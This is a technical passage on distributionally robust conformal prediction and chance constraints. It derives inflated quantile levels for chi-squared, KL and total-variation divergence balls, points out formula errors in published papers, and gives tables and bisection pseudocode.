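|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | s + s²/2 for s ≥ −1, otherwise −½ | 14.24% |
| KL | e^(s−1) | 14.50% |
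| Total variation | max(s, −½) for s ≤ ½, otherwise infinite | 11.00% |

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for smooth divergences, the sensitivity of the worst-case expected cost to a small ball is the standard deviation of the cost. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is √(a(1 − a)). When ρ is small, any smooth generator with second derivative 1 at t = 1 therefore gives approximately the chi-squared formula, a + √(2ρ)·√(a(1 − a)), which is why the chi-squared and KL values are close. The generator ½|t − 1| has a kink at t = 1, and its worst case grows in proportion to ρ instead of √ρ.

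### What the dual adds to the direct proof

The data-processing argument is shorter and needs neither conjugates nor a condition for strong duality, so it is the better proof for coverage alone. But the dual is useful in practice because it gives a valid upper bound even when the minimisation is not solved exactly.

Suppose a user guesses λ = 2 for the chi-squared ball with a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01. With η = a, the dual objective is 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.0225 = 14.25%, barely above the exact worst case of 14.24%. A poor guess of λ = 1 gives 15.5%, which is looser but still a valid upper bound. Anyone can check such a bound by evaluating one expression, without trusting the program that produced the multipliers.

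Each distribution in the ball, by contrast, gives a lower bound on worst-case miscoverage, so a search over distributions that stops early may understate the risk. This lower bound and the upper bound from a pair of multipliers together bracket the worst case.

### Losses with more than two values

Some prediction tasks call for a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose that customers order parcels in pairs, and let the loss be the fraction of the two parcels whose true weight falls outside its prediction set. For the chi-squared ball, the calculation above carries over with the mean and variance of the loss in place of a and a(1 − a). If the ratios stay non-negative, the worst-case expected loss is

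mean + √(2ρ × variance).

In all three cases below the expected loss under P0 is 0.10 and the radius is 0.01.

| Both covered | One covered | Neither covered | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.142 |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.136 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.128 |

The worst case now depends on how the loss varies, so it cannot be computed exactly from the mean loss alone. A threshold chosen with g is still safe for any loss between 0 and 1. Suppose each order is marked as failed with probability equal to its loss. The probability of a failure then equals the expected loss under every distribution, and the marking cannot increase the divergence. The worst-case expected loss is therefore at most 1 − g(1 − m), where m is the expected loss under P0. The first row attains this bound and the last is 1.4 points below it, a margin that a user could recover by solving the full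 dual.

The dual can fail when the loss is unbounded. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the worst-case expectation over a KL ball is finite only if the loss has a light right tail, meaning that E0[e^(tℓ)] is finite for some t > 0. Otherwise it is infinite for every positive radius. For example, if an error exceeds s kg with probability 1/s³ for s ≥ 1, its mean is 1.5 kg, but every KL ball around its distribution contains distributions with arbitrarily large means. Its 90% quantile is 2.15 kg, and the worst case at ρ = 0.01 is only 2.51 kg. Coverage does not have this problem because its loss never exceeds 1, however large the error.

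*Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) applies the worst-case approach to prediction sets with any bounded loss that does not increase as the set grows. The procedure computes the largest expected loss over a ball around the calibration sample and enlarges the sets until that value is at most the target. The expected loss on new data then meets the target with a high probability chosen by the user.

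They use Wasserstein balls, however. A KL ball around the sample contains only reweightings of the observed examples, so it cannot contain a continuous test distribution. The KL ball used here does not have this problem because it is centered on the population distribution P0. A general loss then needs a separate bound on the difference between the sample and P0, but for coverage, ranks provide that step.

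### Earlier results on chance constraints

In operations research, the counterpart of a coverage requirement is a chance constraint, which must hold with at least a given probability. For example, an investor may require a portfolio to reach a target return with at least 90% probability. In the robust version, the constraint must hold with at least that probability under every distribution in a set.

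Hu and Hong show that for a KL ball this robust constraint is an ordinary chance constraint at an adjusted level. Their argument starts from the KL dual above. Some λ must bring it down to α, and with t = e^(1/λ) − 1 this condition becomes

1 + at ≤ e^(−ρ)(1 + t)^α.

Solving for a and choosing the most favourable t gives the largest miscoverage allowed under P0:

sup over t > 0 of [ e^(−ρ)(1 + t)^α − 1 ] / t.

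For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, Hu and Hong compute 0.0629, the number checked above. They also state that minimising the worst-case value-at-risk (the finance term for a quantile of losses) over a KL ball is equivalent to minimising the ordinary value-at-risk at the adjusted level. This is the KL case of Proposition 1 of Cauchois and colleagues.

Hu and Hong credit a similar result to a 2012 version of a paper by Jiang and Guan. The extended version, *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (2013), covers general φ-divergences, which are another name for f-divergences. Jiang and Guan call the reduced tolerance α′ the perturbed risk level. The robust constraint holds exactly when the ordinary one holds with probability 1 − α′ under P0, provided the generator is 1-coercive or the density of P0 is positive everywhere.

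Their formula follows from the two-term dual. The coverage β = 1 − a is high enough if some λ and η make the dual objective at most α. Set w = 1/λ and u = −η/λ, divide the inequality by λ, and solve for β. The smallest sufficient coverage is

1 − α′ = inf over u and w > 0 of [ f*(u + w) − u − αw + ρ ] / [ f*(u + w) − f*(u) ],

where f* must be finite at u + w and the denominator positive.

For 1-coercive generators, this is the inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α) written as a minimum, so any permitted u and w give a level that is high enough. The formula that Cauchois and colleagues use for binary search is a maximum over levels β with h(β, 1 − α) ≤ ρ, so any β that satisfies the inequality is at most the required level. For a KL ball with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the exact level is 93.71%. Fixing λ = 1 and choosing the best η gives a safe level of 94.5%, while β = 0.93 gives h ≈ 0.006, which shows that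 the required level is at least 93%.

In the KL case, Jiang and Guan also derive the equation

ρ = α log(α/α′) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − α′)),

which is h(1 − α′, 1 − α) = ρ written out. For chi-squared they use the generator (t − 1)², so their radius is twice the ρ used here. With a radius of 0.02 and α = 0.1, their closed form gives α′ = 0.0651, which matches the 93.49% found by binary search.

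In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) define the perturbed risk level α′ for any set of distributions, not only f-divergence balls. It is the largest probability an event can have under P0 that guarantees its probability stays within the tolerated risk α under every distribution in the set. If the set is limited only by the condition that no event becomes more than M times as likely as under P0, α′ is α/M. They argue that this set suits control systems, where tolerated risks are small.

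In their example, Heinlein and colleagues fit one ball of each kind around the same 25 normal distributions, with a tolerated risk of 1%. The perturbed level is 0.49% when the ratio is bounded and 0.03% for chi-squared. They report 0 for KL and conclude that the constraint allows no violations. For their KL radius of 0.19, the equation above gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is positive but far too small to use. The comparison favours the ratio bound partly because they choose a wider central distribution for it, with a standard deviation of 2.03 instead of 1.59, so the levels alone do not show which constraint is tighter.

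### What conformal prediction added

The rise in quantile level was therefore not new when Cauchois and colleagues published their paper in 2020. They cite Ben-Tal and co-authors' 2013 paper, and not Hu and Hong or Jiang and Guan. But by combining the result with conformal prediction, they changed what the ball has to cover.

In the work on chance constraints, P0 is a distribution that the analyst assumes or estimates. Jiang and Guan estimate its density from past data and use the ball to allow for errors in the estimate. As data accumulate, their radius shrinks and α′ approaches α. In one KL illustration, α′ gets close to α only after more than 2,000 observations. They acknowledge that their rule for choosing the radius is only approximate for continuous distributions.

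They test the method on portfolios of four assets between 2008 and 2011, using a KL ball and the latest 2,000 days of returns. Over 100 runs, average final wealth is 1.118 with a standard deviation of 0.194, compared with 0.991 and 0.507 for a strategy that maximises past average return. That strategy has no chance constraint, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the raised level from the benefit of having any chance constraint.

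In conformal prediction, the ball covers only the shift between the calibration and test distributions. Its radius doesn't shrink as the calibration set grows, because more calibration data don't reduce that shift. Sampling error is handled separately using ranks, which adds a correction of order 1/n and doesn't require estimating a density.

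## What level do chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls require?

The inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α) is the root of a quadratic equation for a chi-squared ball, while for a KL ball it has no closed form but a short numerical search finds it. The two levels are nearly equal when the radius is small compared with α. At larger radii, the KL level is much closer to 1 than the chi-squared level.

### The chi-squared level in closed form

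For the generator ½(t − 1)², the cheapest shift that moves coverage from β to z has divergence (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for the lower z gives the worst-case coverage function

g(β) = [β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))]₊,

where the subscript + means that zero replaces a negative value.

Write τ = 1 − α for the target coverage. The inflated level is the β above τ that satisfies β − τ = √(2ρβ(1 − β)). Squaring both sides and collecting powers of β gives

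(1 + 2ρ)β² − 2(τ + ρ)β + τ² = 0,

and the larger root is

g⁻¹(τ) = [τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))] / (1 + 2ρ).

For τ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.01, the square root is √0.0019 ≈ 0.0436 and the level is 0.9536/1.02 ≈ 0.9349, which matches the earlier binary search result. The smaller root, 0.849, is the coverage under P0 that the most favourable shift in the ball would raise to 90%.

It is often easier to work with the miscoverage allowed under P0, α′ = 1 − g⁻¹(1 − α). Subtracting the level from 1 and multiplying top and bottom by α + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρα(1 − α)) gives

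α′ = α² / [α + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρα(1 − α))].

At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the fraction is 0.01/0.1536 ≈ 0.0651. It is also better for numerical computation than the formula for the level, because it never subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

Jiang and Guan give a formula that looks quite different. For the generator (t − 1)² and a radius d, their perturbed risk level is

α′ = α − [√(d² + 4d(α − α²)) − (1 − 2α)d] / (2d + 2).

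Substituting d = 2ρ and simplifying gives the fraction above. They state the result for α below ½, but the quadratic gives the right level for every α between 0 and 1.

### A factor of two in the published formula

In the 2020 version of their paper, Cauchois and colleagues first define chi-squared divergence with the generator ½(t − 1)². On the next page they give the closed form for g with 2ρ under the square root, as above, but mistakenly pair it with f(t) = (t − 1)². With this unhalved generator, the minimum divergence needed to shift a probability from β to z is (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)), so the correct function is [β − √(ρβ(1 − β))]₊.

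At a 90% target and a radius of 0.01, the version with 2ρ gives a level of 0.935 and the version with ρ gives 0.926. What happens when a user picks the wrong one depends on the direction of the mistake:

| Generator behind the radius of 0.01 | Term under the root | Level | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(t − 1)² | 2ρβ(1 − β), correct | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| ½(t − 1)² | ρβ(1 − β), too small | 92.6% | 88.9% |
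| (t − 1)² | ρβ(1 − β), correct | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| (t − 1)² | 2ρβ(1 − β), too large | 93.5% | 91.0% |

Anyone who follows the printed pairing literally is in the last row, where the sets are somewhat larger than necessary but the guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail in the second row, and a reader could end up there by "correcting" the formula to ρ while measuring the radius with the halved generator.

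The same ambiguity affects how to read the paper's experiments. The description of the synthetic data gives (t − 1)² as the chi-squared generator, and the experiments on nine regression datasets use ρ = 0.01 with a 95% target. The required level is 97.3% if the radius refers to ½(t − 1)² and 96.8% if it refers to (t − 1)². The difference is small, but anyone replicating the work would have to check the code to know which generator applies.

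### The Kullback–Leibler level by bisection

With f(t) = t log t, the two terms of the divergence simplify and the inflated level is the root β above τ of

τ log(τ/β) + (1 − τ) log((1 − τ)/(1 − β)) = ρ.

The left side is zero at β = τ and increases above τ, where its slope is (β − τ)/(β(1 − β)). It grows without bound as β approaches 1 because the second logarithm does. The equation therefore has exactly one root between τ and 1 for every positive radius. No simple rearrangement isolates β, because β appears in one logarithm and 1 − β in the other.

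Bisection starts from the interval between τ and 1. These are the first six steps for a 90% target and a radius of 0.10, ten times the radius in the earlier chi-squared search:

| Midpoint β | Left side | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0207 | 0.95 to 1 |
| 0.975 | 0.0666 | 0.975 to 1 |
| 0.9875 | 0.1244 | 0.975 to 0.9875 |
| 0.98125 | 0.0896 | 0.98125 to 0.9875 |
| 0.984375 | 0.1050 | 0.98125 to 0.984375 |
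| 0.9828125 | 0.0969 | 0.9828125 to 0.984375 |

Further steps settle at 0.9834. For a radius of 0.01 the same search ends at 0.9371.

Jiang and Guan write the KL level as a minimum over one variable, which is Hu and Hong's formula with x = 1/(1 + t):

g⁻¹(1 − α) = inf over 0 < x < 1 of [1 − e^(−ρ) x^(1−α)] / (1 − x).

Bisection finds the x that gives the lowest level, but any x between 0 and 1 gives a safe one. At ρ = 0.10 and α = 0.1, x = 0.15 gives 0.9834, which matches the bisection result to four decimals. At ρ = 0.01 and the same α, x = 0.6 gives 0.9371.

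These values of x come from the formula for the best x, which is the odds of a miss under P0 divided by the odds of a miss under the worst distribution. For ρ = 0.10, this is (0.0166/0.9834)/(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.152. A user can find a rough level with a few bisection steps, compute x from it, and use that x to get a safe level without further bisection.

### A search for any generator

Closed forms exist only for some divergences, as *When Environments Shift* notes, and otherwise the level comes from a one-dimensional convex problem. In pseudocode, the binary search for a general generator is:

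```
function inflated_level(f, rho, alpha, eps):
    tau = 1 - alpha
    lo = tau
    hi = 1
    while hi - lo > eps:
        beta = (lo + hi) / 2
        cost = beta * f(tau / beta)
             + (1 - beta) * f(alpha / (1 - beta))
        if cost <= rho:
            lo = beta
        else:
            hi = beta
    return hi
```

For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, an implementation should return a level of about 0.9349 with the chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)² and 0.9371 with the Kullback–Leibler generator t log t. If a chi-squared implementation returns 0.9262, its generator lacks the factor ½.

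The accuracy eps has to be small compared with α′. For a KL ball with α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the allowed miscoverage α′ is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷. A search with an accuracy of one in a million could then return level 1, where the quantile is the largest possible score. Searching over the logarithm of 1 − β avoids this problem.

### Levels for 90% and 95% coverage

The table gives the inflated level as a percentage for two targets. All chi-squared radii refer to ½(t − 1)².

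| ρ | Chi-squared, α = 0.10 | KL, α = 0.10 | Chi-squared, α = 0.05 | KL, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.26 | 91.29 | 95.89 | 95.92 |
| 0.005 | 92.62 | 92.73 | 96.77 | 96.89 |
| 0.01 | 93.49 | 93.71 | 97.29 | 97.50 |
| 0.02 | 94.54 | 94.94 | 97.88 | 98.22 |
| 0.05 | 96.11 | 96.87 | 98.65 | 99.19 |
| 0.10 | 97.28 | 98.34 | 99.14 | 99.73 |
| 0.20 | 98.26 | 99.45 | 99.49 | 99.97 |
| 0.50 | 99.15 | 99.97 | 99.77 | 99.9999 |

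Like the worst-case miscoverage at a fixed threshold, the required level rises fastest when ρ is small. For a chi-squared ball at a 90% target, raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 adds 3.49 percentage points to the level, and raising it to 0.02 adds only another 1.05. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the level is concave in ρ for every 1-coercive generator, because the radius needed to bring coverage from β down to τ is an increasing convex function of β, and the inverse of such a function is concave. An error in the radius therefore matters most when the radius is small. A user who assumes 0.001 when the right value is 0.005 sets the level 1.36 points too low, but the same error of 0.004 near a radius of 0.10 hardly changes the level.

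The level rises by fewer percentage points at the 95% target than at the 90% target, but the allowed miscoverage shrinks by a larger factor. At ρ = 0.10, a chi-squared ball cuts the allowed miscoverage from 10% to 2.72%, a factor of 3.7, and from 5% to 0.86%, a factor of 5.8. The KL ball cuts it by factors of 6.0 and 18.6 at the 90% and 95% targets. In each case, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of scores above the new threshold by the same factor.

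For exponential scores with mean 1, a radius of 0.10 raises the 90% threshold from 2.30 to 3.60 for the chi-squared ball and to 4.10 for the KL ball.

### Equal radii are not equal shifts

The chi-squared and KL balls contain different distributions, so the table does not show that KL divergence offers more protection for the same quantile inflation.

Suppose one parcel in a thousand is an oddly shaped object whose weight the model always misjudges, and the model gets every other parcel right. A new customer then makes odd objects 100 times as common, raising their share to one in ten, while the mix of the other parcels stays the same. This shift has a KL divergence of 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of 4.9. A KL ball of radius 0.4 therefore protects against it, but a chi-squared ball of the same radius is far too small to include it.

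Other shifts have a smaller divergence under chi-squared than under KL. If half of the depot's business disappears and the other half doubles its share, the ratios are 0 and 2, the chi-squared divergence is 0.5, and the KL divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At a radius of 0.6, this shift is in the chi-squared ball but not in the KL ball. So neither ball contains the other in general, even though the KL level is higher in every row of the table. The level depends only on how much divergence it takes to make rare events common, and at these radii it takes less under KL.

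To compare the divergences fairly, one can fix the level and ask what radius it covers. For a 90% target the answers are:

| Level | Chi-squared radius | KL radius |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 95% | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 97% | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 49.9 | 0.60 |

A 99% threshold thus guarantees 90% coverage over both a chi-squared ball of radius 0.41 and a KL ball of radius 0.14. The two guarantees describe the same prediction sets. Cauchois and colleagues use this correspondence in their proofs. When the calibration scores are distinct, every calibration score at or above the ordinary threshold is the worst-case quantile for some radius, so choosing a threshold is equivalent to choosing a radius.

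No fixed exchange rate links the two columns, but a bound in chi-squared does imply one in KL. The KL divergence is the average of log L under P, where L is the ratio of P to P0. By Jensen's inequality this is at most the logarithm of the average of L under P. That average equals the average of L² under P0, which is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Hence

KL divergence ≤ log(1 + 2 × chi-squared divergence).

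The conversion preserves the coverage guarantee but gives a higher level than necessary. A chi-squared radius of 0.10 becomes a KL radius of log 1.2 ≈ 0.18, which raises the level for a 90% target from 97.28% to 99.34%. There is no conversion in the other direction, because if P0 is continuous, every KL ball of positive radius contains distributions whose chi-squared divergence from P0 is infinite.

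A constant factor works only for small shifts, and it depends on the second derivative of the generator at t = 1. Jiang and Guan rely on this when they choose a radius that allows for sampling error in a histogram. They use a result of Pardo to set the radius to f″(1)/(2N) times a chi-squared percentile, where N is the number of observations. With 30 bins, 2,000 observations and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0106 for KL and 0.0213 for their generator (t − 1)², whose second derivative at t = 1 is twice as large.

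### When the radius is much larger than α

For a chi-squared ball, the fraction for α′ shows the behaviour directly. When ρ is much larger than α, the square root is close to ρ and the denominator is close to 2ρ, so

α′ ≈ α²/(2ρ).

Doubling a large radius roughly halves the allowed miscoverage. The approximation α²/(2ρ) is always larger than the exact value. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 1, it gives 0.50%, while the exact value is 0.457%. The square root in the exact formula is at most ρ + α, so α²/(2(ρ + α)) never exceeds the exact value. It gives 0.455% in this example.

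For a KL ball, write the equation in terms of α′ = 1 − β, divide by α and take exponentials. The result is

α′(1 − α′)^((1−α)/α) = α(1 − α)^((1−α)/α) · e^(−ρ/α).

When α′ is small, the left side is close to α′, so the allowed miscoverage falls exponentially in ρ/α. It is about 0.0387 × e^(−10ρ) for α = 0.1 and 0.0189 × e^(−20ρ) for α = 0.05. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.0261% and the exact value is 0.0262%. Halving α doubles the exponent, so for KL a stricter target requires a much smaller α′ at the same radius. This also explains why the perturbed level is tiny for the KL ball that Heinlein and colleagues fitted, where ρ/α is 19.

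The contrast comes from what each generator charges for a large density ratio. To bring coverage down to the target, a shift must make an event of probability α′ under P0 occur with probability α, which means multiplying it by t = α/α′. The contribution of this event to the divergence is

α′ f(t) = α · f(t)/t.

The other scores contribute a bounded amount, so for large t, f(t)/t determines the largest ratio t that a radius of ρ allows. For chi-squared, f(t)/t is close to t/2, so the largest ratio is about 2ρ/α, and dividing α by it gives about α²/(2ρ). For KL, f(t)/t is log t, so the largest ratio grows exponentially with ρ/α.

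In the last three rows of the table of radii, raising the level from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99% multiplies the chi-squared radius by about 12 and then by about 10. The KL radius grows by only 0.22 and then 0.23, close to α log 10. A slightly larger KL radius therefore admits a shift in which the rare event is ten times less likely under the original distribution.

The choice of generator can greatly change the threshold. With α = 0.1, ρ = 1 and exponential scores of mean 1, the threshold is 5.4 for a chi-squared ball and 13.3 for a KL ball. For heavy-tailed scores that exceed s with probability 1/s, the thresholds are about 219 and 570,000. In both cases, the KL level is so close to 1 that a finite threshold also requires more than half a million calibration scores. A KL radius several times larger than α makes sense only if the user expects that a very rare kind of failure could become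 common. Otherwise, a chi-squared ball matches the user's concern better and gives usable prediction sets.

Even so, the level stays below 1 for both divergences at every finite radius. Raising an event's probability by a factor of t to reach α contributes α · f(t)/t to the divergence. Both generators are 1-coercive, so this contribution grows without bound as the event gets rarer, though slowly for KL, and eventually exceeds any fixed ρ.

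## Why does total variation behave differently?

Total variation increases by only a bounded amount when a score that never occurred in calibration becomes common. Since f(t)/t stays below ½, raising an event to probability α adds at most α/2 to the divergence, however rare the event was, and removing that probability from other scores adds at most another α/2. If the radius ρ exceeds α, the ball contains distributions that give unseen scores a probability above α, so no finite threshold guarantees coverage of 1 − α. If ρ is below α, the inflated level is 1 − α + ρ.

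### Adding the radius to the level

The formula for g that came from the dual also follows directly from the definition of total variation. TV(P, P0) is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and P0, so if the score is at most q with probability β under P0, it is at most q with probability at least β − ρ under every P in the ball.

Coverage can actually fall that far. For β between ρ and 1, take probability ρ from the scores up to q and give it to scores above q. Coverage becomes β − ρ, and no event changes its probability by more than ρ. For β below ρ, the same move can remove all of the coverage. Hence

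g(β) = max(0, β − ρ).

A threshold meets the target when β − ρ ≥ 1 − α, so for ρ < α the inflated level is

g⁻¹(1 − α) = 1 − α + ρ.

With α = 0.10, a total variation radius of 0.05 raises the required quantile level from 0.90 to 0.95. For exponential scores with mean 1, the threshold then increases from 2.30 to 3.00.

Because the coverage loss does not shrink at high levels, a total-variation radius of 0.01 raises a 90% target only to 91% but uses up the whole 1% error allowance of a 99% target.

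Total variation also has many worst-case distributions for the same threshold. Its generator is a straight line on each side of t = 1, so spreading the change evenly over each side of the threshold doesn't reduce the total variation. In the earlier table of parcel errors, the redraw reduced the chi-squared divergence but left the total variation at 0.042.

Changes that stay on one side of the threshold still count towards the radius. The smooth shift in the earlier example has a total variation of 0.061 but lowers coverage at the 90% quantile by only 2.2 percentage points. A user who measures total variation over the whole score distribution will often raise the level further than the real shift requires.

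### The break at ρ = α

Suppose a faulty camera starts producing blank photographs for 12% of the parcels, while the other parcels are as before, and nobody knows how large the model's errors on the blank photographs can be. The new score distribution is within 0.12 of P0 in total variation, but for any threshold q, all the errors on blank photographs could lie above q. Coverage would then be at most 88%, so no finite threshold guarantees 90%.

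The same construction works for any P0 and any ρ > α. The distribution that draws from P0 with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise returns a fixed score M lies in the ball. If M is above q, coverage is at most 1 − ρ, which is below 1 − α. M can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case quantile is infinite.

Some scores have an upper limit. For example, one minus the model's estimated probability of a label cannot exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 always covers the true label. But that threshold also admits every other label, which makes the prediction set uninformative, and any lower threshold fails in the worst case when ρ > α.

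At ρ = α, the threshold has to cover all of the calibration distribution P0, which is possible if P0 has a known upper bound. For example, if no error under P0 can exceed 6 kg, a threshold of 6 kg gives worst-case coverage of exactly 1 − α. A sample cannot establish such a bound, because for a continuous P0, a new score from P0 exceeds the largest of n calibration scores with probability 1/(n + 1).

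The number of scores needed grows quickly as ρ approaches α from below. The rank rule gives a finite threshold only if n, the number of scores, is at least 1/(α − ρ) − 1. For α = 0.10, the minimum is 19 scores at ρ = 0.05 and 999 at ρ = 0.099.

### Where the general theorem fails

In the 2020 version of their paper, Cauchois and colleagues assume a 1-coercive generator, which ensures that g(1) = 1. The generator for total variation is not 1-coercive, and g(1) = 1 − ρ.

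The error appears when we invert g. If ρ > α, every β ≤ 1 satisfies g(β) ≤ 1 − α, so the general formula for g⁻¹(1 − α) returns level 1. But the worst-case coverage at level 1 is only 1 − ρ, which is less than 1 − α. The theorem relies on the equivalence between g(β) ≥ 1 − α and β ≥ g⁻¹(1 − α), which fails at β = 1.

For scores uniform between 0 and 1, the formula gives a worst-case quantile of 1, but the true value is infinite. If scores under P0 have no upper limit, the quantile of P0 at level 1 is also infinite, so the formula happens to be right.

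The mistake is easy to overlook with data because the resulting threshold can look ordinary. For the twenty parcel errors, with α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.15, a program that applies the formula to the sample without a finite-sample correction takes the quantile at level 1 and returns the largest error, 4.8 kg, which has no 90% guarantee. With the usual rank correction, the program would need the 21st smallest of twenty scores and would return infinity.

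*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar slip in a remark that the worst-case quantile equals the level-1 quantile of P0 whenever ρ ≥ α. For total variation, this is true only when ρ = α. The paper's example, which moves mass ρ from a uniform distribution to an arbitrarily distant point, shows that the quantile is unbounded when ρ > α. The main results are unaffected because they assume ρ < α.

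Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that the test distribution puts no mass where the calibration distribution has none. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, where they monitor robots against rules written in signal temporal logic (STL). Level 1 is then the correct answer for every ρ ≥ α, because the worst-case quantile is the upper end of P0. They also note that the level reaches 1 at ρ = α and that their method then gives no useful bound. The assumption would rule out the blank photographs if they produced errors outside the calibration range.

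### A direct proof for ρ below α

For ρ < α, the formula holds without either assumption. Let q* be the quantile of P0 at level 1 − α + ρ. This level is below 1, so q* is finite. Every P in the ball satisfies

P(S ≤ q*) ≥ P0(S ≤ q*) − ρ ≥ 1 − α,

so no (1 − α)-quantile in the ball exceeds q*.

No threshold smaller than q* works. For any q < q*, the coverage β = P0(S ≤ q) is below 1 − α + ρ, and hence below 1, so P0 has some mass above q. Moving probability ρ (or all of β, if β < ρ) from scores at or below q to scores above q gives a distribution in the ball. Its coverage at q is max(0, β − ρ) < 1 − α, so its (1 − α)-quantile is larger than q. The worst-case quantile is therefore exactly q*.

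The distribution in the second step only reweights scores that P0 already produces, so the answer is the same whether or not the ball includes distributions that produce new scores. Unseen scores affect the result only once ρ > α. The function g is still convex and non-decreasing, as the finite-sample argument requires.

### The slope of the generator at infinity

Other generators fail in the same way if f(t)/t approaches a finite limit c, the slope of f at infinity. Suppose an event has probability e under P0 and m under P. Its contribution to the divergence is e·f(m/e), or m·f(t)/t with t = m/e. As e approaches zero with m fixed, the contribution approaches m·c. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) states this limit as the convention for outcomes whose reference probability is zero.

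We can now find g(1), the worst-case coverage of a threshold that covers all of P0. To lower this coverage to z, the cheapest shift multiplies every P0-probability by z and places the remaining 1 − z on new scores above the threshold. Its divergence is

f(z) + (1 − z)c,

and g(1) is the smallest z for which this is at most ρ.

For total variation, both terms equal (1 − z)/2, which gives g(1) = 1 − ρ. The squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √p0)² over outcomes, has generator (√t − 1)² and slope 1. The shift then costs

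(√z − 1)² + (1 − z) = 2 − 2√z,

so g(1) = (1 − ρ/2)² for ρ up to 2. Reverse KL, with generator −log t, has slope 0. New scores cost nothing in themselves, but scaling down the old ones costs −log z, which gives g(1) = e^(−ρ).

A quantile level below 1 is sufficient only if g(1) is above 1 − α. Setting z = 1 − α gives the critical radius, f(1 − α) + αc. At any larger radius, no finite threshold guarantees 1 − α coverage for every P0.

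| Divergence | Slope c | g(1) | Critical radius, α = 0.10 | Critical radius, α = 0.05 | Level at α = 0.10, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ | 1 − ρ | 0.100 | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | (1 − ρ/2)² | 0.103 | 0.051 | 99.0% |
| Reverse KL | 0 | e^(−ρ) | 0.105 | 0.051 | 97.9% |

The three critical radii are almost equal in these normalisations, but the levels below them differ. For squared Hellinger, the level solves

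√(β(1 − α)) + √((1 − β)α) = 1 − ρ/2,

and for reverse KL it solves

β log(β/(1 − α)) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) = ρ.

The binary search used for KL finds both, but a program should first compare ρ with the critical radius. Above that radius, the search returns 1, which looks like a very high level but means the guarantee has failed.

Unlike a finite KL divergence, a finite reverse KL divergence allows new scores to appear, but it doesn't allow scores that had positive probability in calibration to disappear, because −log t is infinite at t = 0. Switching from KL to reverse KL can therefore turn a ball whose level is always below 1 into one with a critical radius near α.

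### Limiting the density ratio instead

A user who expects rare errors to become more common, but by no more than some factor, can bound the density ratio dP/dP0 by a constant Γ ≥ 1. An event with probability a under P0 then has probability at most Γa under P. The threshold is safe when Γa ≤ α, which gives the level

1 − α/Γ.

This is the same rule as the perturbed risk level α/M from work on chance constraints. The bound is exact, since multiplying the probability a of scores above the threshold by Γ and scaling down the rest produces miscoverage Γa. The constraint also fits the general theorem because its generator, which is zero for ratios up to Γ and infinite beyond, is 1-coercive. The level therefore stays below 1 for every finite Γ.

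For 90% coverage (α = 0.10), a ratio bound of 2 and a total-variation radius of 0.05 both require the 95% quantile of P0. For 95% coverage, the ratio bound requires the 97.5% quantile, but the total-variation ball requires a threshold that covers all of P0. For 99% coverage, the ratio bound requires the 99.5% quantile, and no finite threshold is enough for the total-variation ball.

The ratio bound also permits large changes in total variation. When half of the depot's business disappears, as in the earlier example, the total variation is 0.5, far beyond the critical radius for any usual target. But no parcel becomes more than twice as common, so the 95% quantile still guarantees 90% coverage. If the blank photographs produce errors outside the calibration range, however, no finite Γ describes the shift, although total variation can measure it.

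### The coverage gap without inflation

The same calculation gives the possible loss of coverage if the user keeps the ordinary threshold. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) call this loss the coverage gap in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They observe that if the calibration and test data together are within total variation ρ of an exchangeable sequence, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction falls by at most ρ.

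This bound applies to independent calibration scores from P0 and one independent test score from P. Replacing the test score with a draw from P0 makes the sequence exchangeable and changes its joint distribution by TV(P, P0). Coverage is an event defined by these n + 1 scores, so its probability changes by at most the same amount. Running the ordinary procedure with target 1 − α + ρ therefore gives at least 1 − α coverage after the shift. The inflated level and the coverage gap come from the same inequality, solved for the level or for the coverage.

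The main theorem of Barber and colleagues gives a weaker bound in this setting. It uses the total variation distance between the data sequence and the same sequence with the test point and one calibration point swapped, averaged over the calibration points. For independent data, each swap changes two distributions, so the distance can reach 2ρ − ρ². At ρ = 0.05, the bound on the coverage loss is close to 9.75 percentage points instead of 5. To guarantee 90% coverage, a user would then have to raise the level to about 99.75% instead of 95%.

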